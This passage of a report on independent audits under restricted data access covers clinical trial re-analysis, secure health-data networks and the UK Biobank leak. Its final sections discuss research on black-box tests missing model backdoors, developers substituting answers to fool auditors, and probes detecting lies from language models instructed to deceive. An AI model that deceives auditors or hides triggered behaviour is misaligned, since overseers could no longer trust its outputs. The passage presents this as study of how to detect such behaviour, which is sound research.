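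An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 considered it a failed trial because neither drug had clearly beaten the placebo. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for this age group.

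The public article was therefore already in serious doubt when outsiders asked to re-analyse the trial. They belonged to the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative, which invites companies to correct misreported trials and encourages independent researchers to do so if the companies decline. GSK did not offer to correct this one. The outsiders submitted an analysis plan in October 2013, and GSK approved it in December. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reported the re-analysis in *The BMJ*.

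GSK had already published its clinical study report, the long internal account of the trial. It supplied the data on individual patients only through a remote desktop, a type of secure research environment. After further negotiation, it added about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which the trial's doctors had recorded what happened to each patient.

The team nicknamed the system "the periscope". It showed one page of a form at a time, and the team could not print, annotate or sort the pages. While the work was under way, Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* that they had to enter several passwords several times and could use only the software inside the window. Examining 93 of the 275 forms took about 1,000 hours, or nearly 11 hours per patient. At that rate, all 275 would have taken about 3,000 hours.

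These obstacles affected the quality of the audit as well as its cost. Ideally, several people would have classified the adverse events independently and compared their answers, but only one person could do the main reading, with a colleague checking the ambiguous cases. At least 1,000 pages were also missing from the forms the auditors opened. A sheet in one form listed pages 114 to 223 as missing, with no reason given.

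### How the conclusions changed

The reversal on efficacy did not depend on the restricted forms. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their calculations and those in GSK's public report. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and by 9.1 on placebo. The trial's protocol had treated a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter, and the observed difference of 1.6 could easily have arisen by chance. None of the other outcomes named in the protocol favoured either drug.

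The 2001 article had reached a different conclusion by reporting four favourable outcomes that were not in the protocol. Adding outcomes late is a problem because a researcher who tests enough of them will probably find one that looks good by chance. GSK stated in its report that it chose these four about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. The re-analysts repeatedly asked for the document that would show this but never received it.

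For harms, the records behind the summaries mattered more. The table shows how many patients each account identified as having suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.

| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the increase came from how events were classified. The company had filed most suicidal events under "emotional lability", a term that would alarm few readers. The article had also combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in all three trial groups and hid the difference between the groups. Another part came from including the weeks when patients tapered off the drug. Le Noury and colleagues accept that treating that period, or three debatable cases, differently would change the totals.

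In the forms, the team found adverse events that the company had never copied into its tables. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team checked, the tables listed 136 events and the forms listed 159. The team had deliberately chosen patients who dropped out or were known to have become suicidal, so the 14% of events missing for this group can't be assumed to be missing for every patient. A random sample would have supported a firmer estimate for the whole trial, but it might have missed some of the most serious cases.

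One of the re-analysts had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another for advice on a class action over Study 329. The team disclosed this and posted its detailed tables and code publicly, so a reader who suspects bias can reclassify the events in the published lists. Checking the 77,000 pages still requires GSK's approval. GSK responded in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data* (2015) that it had helped the team by providing the data and that this reflected its commitment to transparency.

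The re-analysis had little effect on the original article's formal standing for a decade. On 30 September 2025, the journal attached an expression of concern, which warns readers of unresolved doubts. A lawyer had sued the journal's owner and its publisher three weeks earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good. The journal had not finished its review or retracted the article by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

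### Surgisphere's missing database

Surgisphere was a small US company that claimed to collect electronic health records from hospitals around the world. In April 2020, its owner, Sapan Desai, co-wrote a preprint on COVID-19 patients and the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. The preprint reported that 0.7% of patients who received the drug died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not. A revised version, which compared similar patients, put the death rate on ivermectin at 1.4%, twice the original figure. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* counts the preprint among the problematic publications behind the drug's popularity.

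Two leading journals then published papers based on Surgisphere's data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* paper examined heart disease and heart drugs in 8,910 patients at 169 hospitals. The *Lancet* paper, published on 22 May, claimed to cover 96,032 patients at 671 hospitals and reported that those who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die.

The *Lancet* paper lasted two weeks. *COVID-19 therapeutics* gives the sequence:

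- On 2 June, *The Lancet* warned readers that scientists had raised serious questions about the paper. France's medicines agency had meanwhile stopped trials from enrolling new patients to test hydroxychloroquine.
- On 4 June, the World Health Organization announced that the safety board of its own trial had reviewed the available deaths and saw no reason to change the trial.
- On 5 June, some of the paper's authors retracted it because they could not complete an independent audit of the data.

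The researchers withdrew their *New England Journal* paper the same week. They had commissioned outside reviewers to examine the database, but Surgisphere would not transfer it, citing client agreements and confidentiality. *Open science saves lives* also notes that the company had never shared the data publicly. Co-authors had put their names to results without seeing the raw records.

Confidentiality is a weak reason for refusing an auditor who would sign a contract and work under controlled conditions, as the teams at Oregon and York had done. Even with a copy of the database, anyone auditing Surgisphere also had to ask the hospitals whether they had supplied the records, because two teams analysing an invented dataset would get consistent results.

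On the day of the retraction, researchers running a large British trial called RECOVERY announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. Their trial answered the medical question with new patients and a better method, but it did not make Surgisphere's paper reliable, because a drug can be useless even if the database that first suggested so cannot be trusted. A second team may have no equivalent of RECOVERY when it checks a unique AI system or a trial that nobody can repeat, and the original records then become much more important.

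### How much outsiders use YODA

YODA continued after Medtronic left. Johnson & Johnson began sharing its trials through the project in 2014, and *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of Ad26.COV2.S*, a vaccine paper by Tapia-Calle, Aguilar and colleagues, still directs requests for the company's trial data to YODA. Access is credentialed. Like PhysioNet, YODA requires applicants to complete training and sign a data use agreement, but it also requires a research proposal.

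Yale's reviewers judge each proposal without knowing who wrote it or who funds it. The company may say whether the data exist and whether it has done a similar analysis, but it cannot veto the request. YODA posts the approved proposals and the reviews online. Researchers must make their results public, and the agreement bars them from using the data in litigation or for commercial purposes. An expert preparing a lawsuit like those over paroxetine therefore could not get the data this way.

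Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, who included employees of both companies, counted what had happened to the Johnson & Johnson data by August 2018:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Trials listed | 270 |
| Requests received | 100 |
| Requests approved | 90 |
| Requests rejected | 0 |
| Requests withdrawn or closed | 8 |
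| Projects with access to data | 82 |
| Projects with at least one publication | 11 |
| Projects abandoned after access | 19 |

The other two requests were awaiting revision, and most of the projects with access were still running, so the 11 are not a final success rate. But permission was clearly not the main obstacle. Researchers abandoned projects because they ran out of time or lacked the statistical skills to work inside the secure platform. Users also reported that its programs sometimes closed without warning and lost their work. Three applicants withdrew because they could not take the data out of the platform. Medtronic's data had been easier to use because Yale sent the files directly to approved teams. Teams that gave up had to certify that they had destroyed the files. Ross and colleagues reported no case under either system of anyone passing data on.

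Only 24 of the 100 requests aimed to validate earlier research on a treatment's effectiveness or safety. More than twice as many proposed new research on those subjects. One resulting publication reproduced a trial of a heart catheter, but most researchers wanted the records to answer their own questions. A company that opens its data therefore cannot assume that anyone will check its claims. Yale ensured that Medtronic's claims were checked by paying two teams to do it.

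## Clinical networks that bring the analysis to the data

PhysioNet sends approved researchers copies of patient records, as Yale did with Medtronic's. Once a copy has been sent, the organization that sent it depends on every user to keep to the contract. In some health networks, researchers instead send in a program that runs where the records are, and only its results come out. Some researchers want AI developers to answer auditors' queries in the same way.

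The arrangement can also help a second auditor check the first team's work, because the records and the team's program may both still be in place. Whether rerunning the program gives the same answer depends on how the network is built.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY analyses the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England, which stay with the organisations that already store them. The Bennett Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, runs it. Going by the accounts of the Bennett Institute (2025) and OpenSAFELY itself, a study has five steps:

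1. The researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on dummy data, which are randomly generated records laid out like the real ones.
2. The researcher posts the code on GitHub, a website for sharing programs, with a description of the project.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records. A public web page shows what ran, who requested it and when.
4. The researcher views the resulting tables, graphs and error logs inside a secure environment.
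5. Trained checkers examine whatever the researcher wants to take out.

*The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a patient notice from Clifton Rise Family Practice, says that researchers must pass a course in safe data handling before they can view results.

A critic needs an approved project to rerun a study, but doesn't need the original team's help because the code is already public. The results may not match exactly, since GPs keep adding to patients' records and patients change GP practices.

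Because the log is public, even critics without data access can look up which analyses a team ran and when, including those it left out of its paper. The researchers who re-analysed Study 329 had no such record.

The drawback is that researchers cannot look at individual patients' records. If a diagnostic tool seems to fail unusually often at one GP surgery, an auditor would want to open a few records to see why. In OpenSAFELY, the auditor can only write more code and look at more totals.

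### OHDSI

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) is an international network of hospitals, universities and other holders of health records. Its members convert their records into a shared format, the OMOP Common Data Model, so a heart attack has the same code in every database. A study's leader writes one program and sends it to the sites that agree to take part. Each site runs the program on its own computers, inspects the output and returns summary figures, which the leader combines.

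Replication is unusually easy here because any group with records in the OMOP format can run a published program on its own patients' records, without asking the original sites or guessing what the first team meant. Reproduction is harder because every original site has to run the program again.

Sites that run identical code share its mistakes. If the program counts a follow-up visit as a new heart attack, ten hospitals will agree on the wrong rate. Each hospital also converts its own records into the format the code reads, and an outsider who sees only the summary figures cannot tell whether it did so correctly.

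### N3C

The US National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which the National Institutes of Health set up in 2020, collects patient records in one place. Hospitals sent in the records of people with COVID-19 and of comparable patients, and N3C converted the records to the OMOP format. Researchers analyse them in a secure research environment.

Access has three tiers. The lowest contains synthetic records, which imitate real ones. The middle tier contains real patient records with shifted dates and shortened postal codes. The highest tier, which requires the most approvals, is a limited data set as HIPAA defines it, with true dates and full postal codes. The researcher's institution signs a data use agreement, and each project needs its own approval.

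A second team can open the same records as the first only if it has the same tier of access. A critic in the middle tier, for example, could not repeat a study that compared death rates before and after a particular month.

| | OpenSAFELY | OHDSI | N3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With the organisations that store GPs' records | At each site | In one secure environment |
| Who can rerun a study | Teams with an approved project | The original sites, or anyone with records in the same format | Approved users with the same tier of access |
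| What may leave | Tables and graphs that pass a check | Summary figures that each site agrees to return | Summary results that pass a check |
| Main obstacle to an exact match | The records keep changing | Every site must take part again | The second team needs the same tier and the same release of the data |

### What output checks do to a second analysis

A table without names can still identify someone. If it shows one man over 90 with a rare disease in a small district, his neighbours may recognise him. Networks therefore hide small counts. OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server*, one version of the project's documentation, tells researchers to redact any result based on a count of seven or fewer. N3C hides counts below 20.

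These rules hide the counts of rare harms, which safety audits are often meant to find. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 3% of cases. In a group of 200 patients it would miss about six, and OpenSAFELY's rule would hide that number, so a reader could not tell whether the tool missed two patients or seven. The group would need about 270 patients for the count to reach eight, the smallest that OpenSAFELY's rule would show, and about 670 for it to reach N3C's threshold of 20.

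A second analysis also creates a privacy risk that the first did not. Suppose one team reports 103 patients with a complication. A critic repeats the study without patients from one small clinic and reports 100. Anyone can learn by subtraction that three patients at that clinic had the complication, though neither paper published that small number. Careful re-analyses are especially likely to produce such differences because they often change one rule at a time.

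OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* says that checkers cannot consider everything already public, and it now requires researchers to round counts as well as hide small ones. If both teams round to the nearest five, they publish 105 and 100, and subtracting one from the other no longer gives the true number. But a second team that found 106 patients would also publish 105, so readers could not tell an exact reproduction from an approximate one.

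Rounding hardly matters for a result based on tens of thousands of patients. An approved critic can also see exact counts inside the secure environment, but can fully compare them with the first team's results only if the unrounded versions are still there.

Checking outputs requires unusual skills. In 2019 the Office for National Statistics commissioned a course for output checkers from the University of the West of England. The course covers which tables are risky and what to do when a researcher is unhappy about a rejection. By May 2023 more than 40 OpenSAFELY researchers had attended a version with examples from their own system, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023).

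### REPEAT: 150 studies on the same databases

The REPEAT project tested how often a second team with the same data gets the same answer. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce 150 published studies on the effects of drugs and other treatments in everyday care, using the same four databases as the original researchers. Three contained US insurance claims, and the fourth, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, contained British GP records. The team held licences or data use agreements for all four, and an advisory committee also had to approve a separate protocol for each study on the British data.

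Six groups worked from the papers, their appendices and other public material, without seeing the results they were supposed to match. When a paper left something out, they made an assumption and wrote it down.

Of the 150 studies, 118 compared treatments. Each reported a ratio, such as a hazard ratio, in which 1 means that patients did equally well on either treatment. The team divided each original ratio by the one it calculated, so a result of 1.0 means the two ratios matched exactly.

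| Agreement between original and reproduction | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.85 |
| Original ratio divided by reproduced ratio, median | 1.0 |
| Middle half of these values | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Full range | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Estimates within about 10% of each other | 36% |
| Estimates within about 20% of each other | 62% |
| Both estimates favoured the same treatment | 82% |
| Confidence intervals overlapped | 86% |

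Only 36% of the estimates matched to within 10%, but rounding makes the middle half look tighter than it was, which could suggest that half did. In 16% of studies, one version gave a clear statistical result (a p-value of 0.01 or less) and the other did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

The reproduced estimate was closer to "no effect" than the original in 52% of cases, about what chance would produce, so the differences do not suggest that the original researchers exaggerated. The studies' funding source also made no meaningful difference to how well they reproduced.

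Missing detail was the most familiar cause of failure. Wang and colleagues checked 250 papers for clear reporting, and all but three required assumptions in at least one major category. In one breast cancer study, 97% of patients scored zero on a "modified" index of other illnesses, but only 12% did in the reproduction. The paper did not say how the index had been modified. When the team guessed that it left out cancer itself, the reproduced figure rose only to 74%.

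Other papers described their methods inconsistently. For example, a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat reported counting an outcome only when it was the main diagnosis, but cited a method that counted any diagnosis. The original hazard ratio was 0.6 times the reproduced one under the first rule and 1.4 times under the second, so neither rule clearly explained the published figure.

Some attempts to reproduce studies failed because the data had changed, which clearer writing could not have prevented. One study had examined deaths among people who took benzodiazepines, a type of sedative. The team reproducing it used the same years of the same database under the same licence, but the provider had since added older, sicker patients and more information about deaths. The reproduced death rate was higher by 13 to 16 deaths per 100 patients followed for a year. Researchers rarely if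 ever report which version of a database they used, and many of these databases don't number their versions consistently. PhysioNet avoids this problem by publishing fixed releases of MIMIC.

Only 7% of the reproduced studies referred to any analysis code. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about open code as a remedy than Johnson and colleagues were after their work on MIMIC. The code that selects the patients for one study can run to thousands of lines, and even an experienced programmer may struggle to find the scientific decisions in it. A critic needs the code to reproduce a result, and also a plain description to judge whether the result makes sense. *HARmonized Protocol Template to Enhance Reproducibility of hypothesis evaluating real‐world evidence studies* (Wang, Pottegård and colleagues, 2022), since published by a task force with the same first author as leader, provides a standard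 template for such descriptions.

REPEAT covered well-established databases that independent researchers can license, so its results may be too optimistic for data that only one team has ever handled. Matching a study's results also did not show that the study was right, because some flawed studies reported their methods so clearly that REPEAT reproduced their flawed results.

### Certified results in economics

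Economists often use tax files, customs records and company data that they cannot pass on. The American Economic Association (AEA) employs a data editor whose staff check that authors' code produces the results in their papers. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* describes how they do this when the data are confidential:

- Some contracts let an author add a new research assistant, and the journal's checker can join on the same terms.
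- The checker can apply for access independently, if the holder accepts applications.
- The checker can log in to a computer that already has permission to hold the data. Harvard Business School and Uppsala University have both allowed this.
- The editor can ask someone who already has access to run the code.

The French agency cascad specialises in rerunning researchers' code and certifying whether the results match. Its staff can quickly get access, case by case, to France's secure centre for confidential data, and the AEA asked them to check a paper based on French customs records.

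Over about 12 months in 2022 and 2023, authors told the AEA 112 times that it might be able to see their data privately. The editor pursued 86 of these offers and also approached other data holders directly in 22 cases, some of which overlapped. A checker obtained access in 84 cases. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *External reproducibility checks* tells outside checkers to log every run where possible, record each problem and how they solved it, write a standard report, and delete the data when the editor has no more questions.

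Unlike in an audit by invitation, the journal rather than the author chooses the checker, and the check takes place before publication, when the author has a strong reason to cooperate. A safety auditor with confidential evidence could arrange something similar by providing for a second checker in the contract before the audit starts.

A certificate of this kind covers only whether the code and data produce the published numbers. Reanalysis of Study 329, for example, confirmed GSK's efficacy figures but not the published conclusion. The check can also fail because the checker and the author have different data. Users outside Europe receive only a 95% sample of one German household survey, so an American checker cannot match a European author's figures exactly. When access depends on a personal relationship with a company, the most a paper can honestly say about access may be that nobody else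 can get the data. The AEA publishes such papers anyway, while a few other journals require authors to supply simulated data, which at least show that the code runs.

### UK Biobank records offered for sale

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified records under a contract. In 2024 it moved almost all new work onto a secure platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their own results, and no one checked whether these contained volunteers' records.

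On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings that appeared to sell individual records, one of which advertised data on all 500,000 participants. It believes people altered the records to pass as results, then exported them. The lead researchers at two hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The third case remains partly unexplained.

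UK Biobank could not verify these accounts. Alibaba removed the three listings, which UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed. UK Biobank believes no data were sold, although one of its contractors obtained an extract of real records from one listing.

Data also leaked through code sharing, the practice that critics of irreproducible research most often recommend. Journals commonly ask researchers to post their code, and some posted participants' records with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation from March 2026 that found dozens of such exposures. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's consent, a reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find their diagnoses in the data. BMJ Group's *Protecting health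 data at UK Biobank* reports at least 80 legal takedown notices. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that he had no evidence that anyone had been identified unwillingly.

The leak is a good reason not to let researchers hold the records, but only a weak reason to oppose open code. OpenSAFELY requires every team to publish its code, but teams have only dummy data on their own computers. UK Biobank has also concluded that researchers should not hold the records, and it is trying to recover the data it released earlier. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had not confirmed that they deleted data after their contracts ended.

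UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved and, on 23 April, closed the platform to everyone. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) announced that it would reopen in phases. At first, researchers will not be able to export any results. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system should take over by early 2027. Institutions will regain access only if they have completed their training and reports and deleted old data, and anyone who posts participants' records with their code will face sanctions.

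UK Biobank is also reviewing whether AI models trained on its records could reproduce those records when prompted. If it decides they can, a model trained on the platform might have to stay there. An outside auditor would then have to qualify for access to the platform just to test the model.

### Delay, cost and gatekeeping

The closure shows how a failure of control can disrupt other researchers' work. In April, UK Biobank told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May, and it later changed the date to September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had approved the platform, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health data authorities. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to discuss the staged reopening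 on 16 December.

For at least six months, anyone who doubted a UK Biobank study could not rerun it unless they already held a lawful copy of the data. Researchers complained of terminated analyses, missed thesis deadlines and money lost on paid access. UK Biobank extended projects by six months and covered the storage costs, which compensates teams for lost time but doesn't help anyone who needed results in June.

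UK Biobank had put off manual checks because of their cost. It estimated that they would require more than 80 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 360 researchers on its mailing list. It was designing an automated system instead, but the leak came before the system was ready. The saving looks poor in hindsight, because even slow checks would have let some research continue, whereas the closure stopped all work on the platform. UK Biobank says the automated system will be the first of its kind, so nobody knows yet how often it will block harmless results or let records through.

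Critics also disagree about who should control access. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that data holders must monitor how people use the data as well as vet them before they enter. According to the BMJ editorial, UK Biobank's reputation has been tarnished by a series of scandals, including a 2024 case in which a team promoting racist pseudoscience claimed to have obtained its data. The privacy group medConfidential favours secure environments, but in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) it accuses established British research institutions of failing to keep up.

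Data holders reply that no use of data is free of risk. One such response, collected by the Science Media Centre, says that people should be able to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee accepts that restricting access reduces what researchers can do, but it wants "minimal tolerance" for risks to data security.

Stricter technical controls can make it easier to win political support for data access. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and medConfidential had all objected to earlier plans for analysing GP records on a national scale, but they supported OpenSAFELY, where researchers never handle the records.

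In July 2026 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care published guidance on access to genomic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance is built around the "Five Safes": safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank had adopted these principles before the leak, but it checked outputs by reviewing researchers' published papers, which could not stop someone from exporting a file to sell.

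## Experiments on how access changes what an audit finds

An auditor who gets only rounded counts, partial records or a model's answers can rarely tell how much the restriction changed the finding, because usually nobody has done the same audit with full access. Researchers can measure the effect in a simulation by auditing a system whose faults they already know, first with full access and then with less.

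### Fairness audits with less data

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated fairness audits of two prediction models. One predicted which of about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other used about 221,700 survey records to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The team trained each model on 70% of the data and audited it on the other 30%, over 100 random splits.

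The audits tested whether the models treated racial groups differently. For parole, the main measure was the difference between the shares of Black and White people the model labelled likely to reoffend. For insurance, it was the average difference between the groups in two rates: how often the model predicted coverage for people who had it, and how often it did so for people who had none. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the team also created versions with large ones.

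They compared three levels of access, each of which resembles a real audit:

- Totals only. The auditor receives tables that count right and wrong predictions in each group. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such tables to examine an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.
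- Individual records and the model's predictions. ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained these through a public records request for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending.
- Individual records without predictions. The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, and trains a copy. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, worked in a similar way in 2023 when it audited a fraud detection algorithm used by the family allowance fund.

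The unrestricted audit gave a 95% confidence interval for each racial gap. The team calculated what share of the estimates from restricted data fell inside that interval. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the two datasets and two sizes of gap. The shares for individual records are for auditors who could obtain the model's predictions.

| What the auditor received | Share of estimates inside the full audit's interval |
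|---|---|
| Totals for everyone, with differential privacy at ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Totals for everyone, with differential privacy at ε = 0.05 | 63% to 99% |
| A random 30% of the records | 64% to 72% |
| Records without the least important variable | 12% to 93% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49% to 95% |
| Synthetic records | Under 1% to 7% |

Estimates from partial data can miss the full audit's interval without leading to a wrong conclusion. Thirty percent of the insurance audit data still covers about 20,000 people, which is enough for a precise estimate, but about a third of the estimates fell outside the full audit's interval because it was so narrow. Small samples are more likely to mislead. When the true gap on parole was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 pointed the wrong way, suggesting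 that the model slightly disadvantaged White people.

Missing variables made the audits less reliable because the auditor had to run incomplete records through the model, which changed its predictions for the same people. Zaccour and colleagues judged that the parole audit could lose about five minor variables before it became unreliable, and the insurance audit about two. But in their detailed results, when the parole model had a large racial gap, removing only the least important variable left 12% of estimates inside the interval.

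A data holder can avoid this problem by attaching the model's original predictions before deleting any variables. The auditor then needs only each person's group, prediction and actual outcome to measure a racial gap. That satisfies data minimisation without distorting the estimate, although the auditor can no longer investigate why the gap exists.

Synthetic records did worst. Of the four programs the team used to generate them, PrivBayes made every model look fair, whether its racial gap was small or large. The other three preserved some of the difference but understated it. A critic with access only to N3C's lowest tier, which holds synthetic records, would therefore need evidence that those records preserve such gaps before using them to test a model for discrimination.

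Auditors who trained their own copy of the model got results about as reliable as those who had its predictions, provided both tested on the same number of people. But training the copy used most of their records. For parole, they would have needed about 160% more data to get 90% of estimates inside the interval. They also needed accurate information about the model's type and settings, which an uncooperative organisation might not give them.

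Zaccour, Binns and Rocher's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, advises taking a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. The advice is right for synthetic records and for models with large disparities. But when a fair model's records had more values missing for the disadvantaged group, the audit exaggerated the disparity. An auditor who finds a small disparity in incomplete data should therefore check which group has more missing values before accusing anyone.

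### How noise affects small groups

Differential privacy did much better than synthetic data, but how well it works depends on group size. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people to a count.

Suppose a model flags 20% of the people in a group of 50, which is 10 people. Noise of 14 could change the published count to 24 or minus 4, shifting the rate by 28 percentage points, so the auditor learns almost nothing. In a group of 5,000, the model flags 1,000 people, and the same noise shifts the rate by only 0.28 points. The auditor would barely notice this, because random sampling already shifts the rate by about 0.57 points.

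Making a group 100 times larger divides the error from privacy noise by 100 but divides sampling error by only 10. With a 20% rate and ε = 0.1, the two errors are equal in a group of about 1,250 people, and privacy noise is the larger error in smaller groups.

Zaccour and colleagues found a similar pattern. With more than 5,000 people, they considered estimates reliable even at ε = 0.05 (strong protection). With 1,000 people, they recommended an ε of at least about 0.5. They were judging whether an auditor would reach the wrong conclusion, and estimates of the gap's exact size were less reliable. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, only 8% of estimates for the insurance model with a large gap fell inside the full audit's interval. Their published results for small gaps are identical to two decimal places for samples of 1,000 and 5,000 people. This looks like a copying error, so those results are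 of little use for judging the effect of sample size.

Audits often need to examine small groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Members of these groups may be the easiest to identify and the most exposed to discrimination, so they need privacy protection and accurate statistics more than most. Noisy totals can't fully provide both. Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish such totals as a minimum, and to let auditors study the real records in secure research environments.

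### The case against black-box audits

An auditor with perfect data may still be unable to see inside the model. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and reading its answers. They had several reasons beyond the danger that a developer adjusts its model to known test questions:

- Black-box tests have missed backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.
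- A language model's explanation of its own decision often does not match how it reached the decision.
- Auditors who cannot fine-tune a model cannot check whether a little extra training would restore a harmful ability that safety training had only suppressed.
- Black-box tests can show that a model fails without showing which part of the system to repair.

Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. But they based their own argument on a review of what different techniques can do, and did not run a trial that gave auditors different levels of access and compared their findings.

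### Trading access for queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran such a comparison. They also varied the number of queries and the computing power available for analysis, both of which auditors have to negotiate or pay for. If more queries can make up for less access, a developer that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer extra queries instead.

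Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, that performed one audit task. For each combination of resources, they trained the probe on examples with known answers and then tested it on new ones. They measured computing power by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times and drew contour lines through those that performed equally well.

The first level of access provided the model's final answer, and the next added the model's confidence in that answer. Further levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation that users don't see, starting with the one nearest the output.

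| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to work out | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer had substituted the model's response to a different input | Whether a language model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
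| Queries or transcripts | 4 to 100 | 1 to 1,400 | 100 to 3,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access to internals | The first hidden layer |

Access to the models' internals made little difference to the fairness audits. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees the outputs.

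The benefit from computing power may be partly due to the method. Some of the smallest probes had only one or two artificial neurons per layer and had to process 100 queries at once. An auditor could also estimate the gap by subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's, which takes almost no computing power. The result for queries should apply more widely, since any auditor needs enough cases to estimate an average.

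### When the developer substitutes answers

The second task tested a kind of cheating in which an auditor submits one person's details and the developer returns the model's answer for someone else. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the most similar person who received the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

The measure of detection was AUROC, here the probability that the probe rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had, because a bare "no" does not show whose details produced it.

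The model's raw confidence score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the input that later layers discard. Increasing the number of queries helped up to about 100 per model.

This strongly supports Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who control what the auditor sees, but it does not prove that access to internals will expose such developers. The simulated developer also handed over the hidden layers from the substituted input, so the probe could look for a mismatch. Goyal and colleagues expect convincing fake layers to be harder to produce than a fake answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake the layers.

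An auditor who runs the model directly doesn't have this problem. A black-box auditor could guard against it by repeating some queries through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. This takes little effort, but it only works if the developer has already released the model.

### Lie detection

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from four openly available language models. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

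The table shows the average AUROC for detecting lies.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

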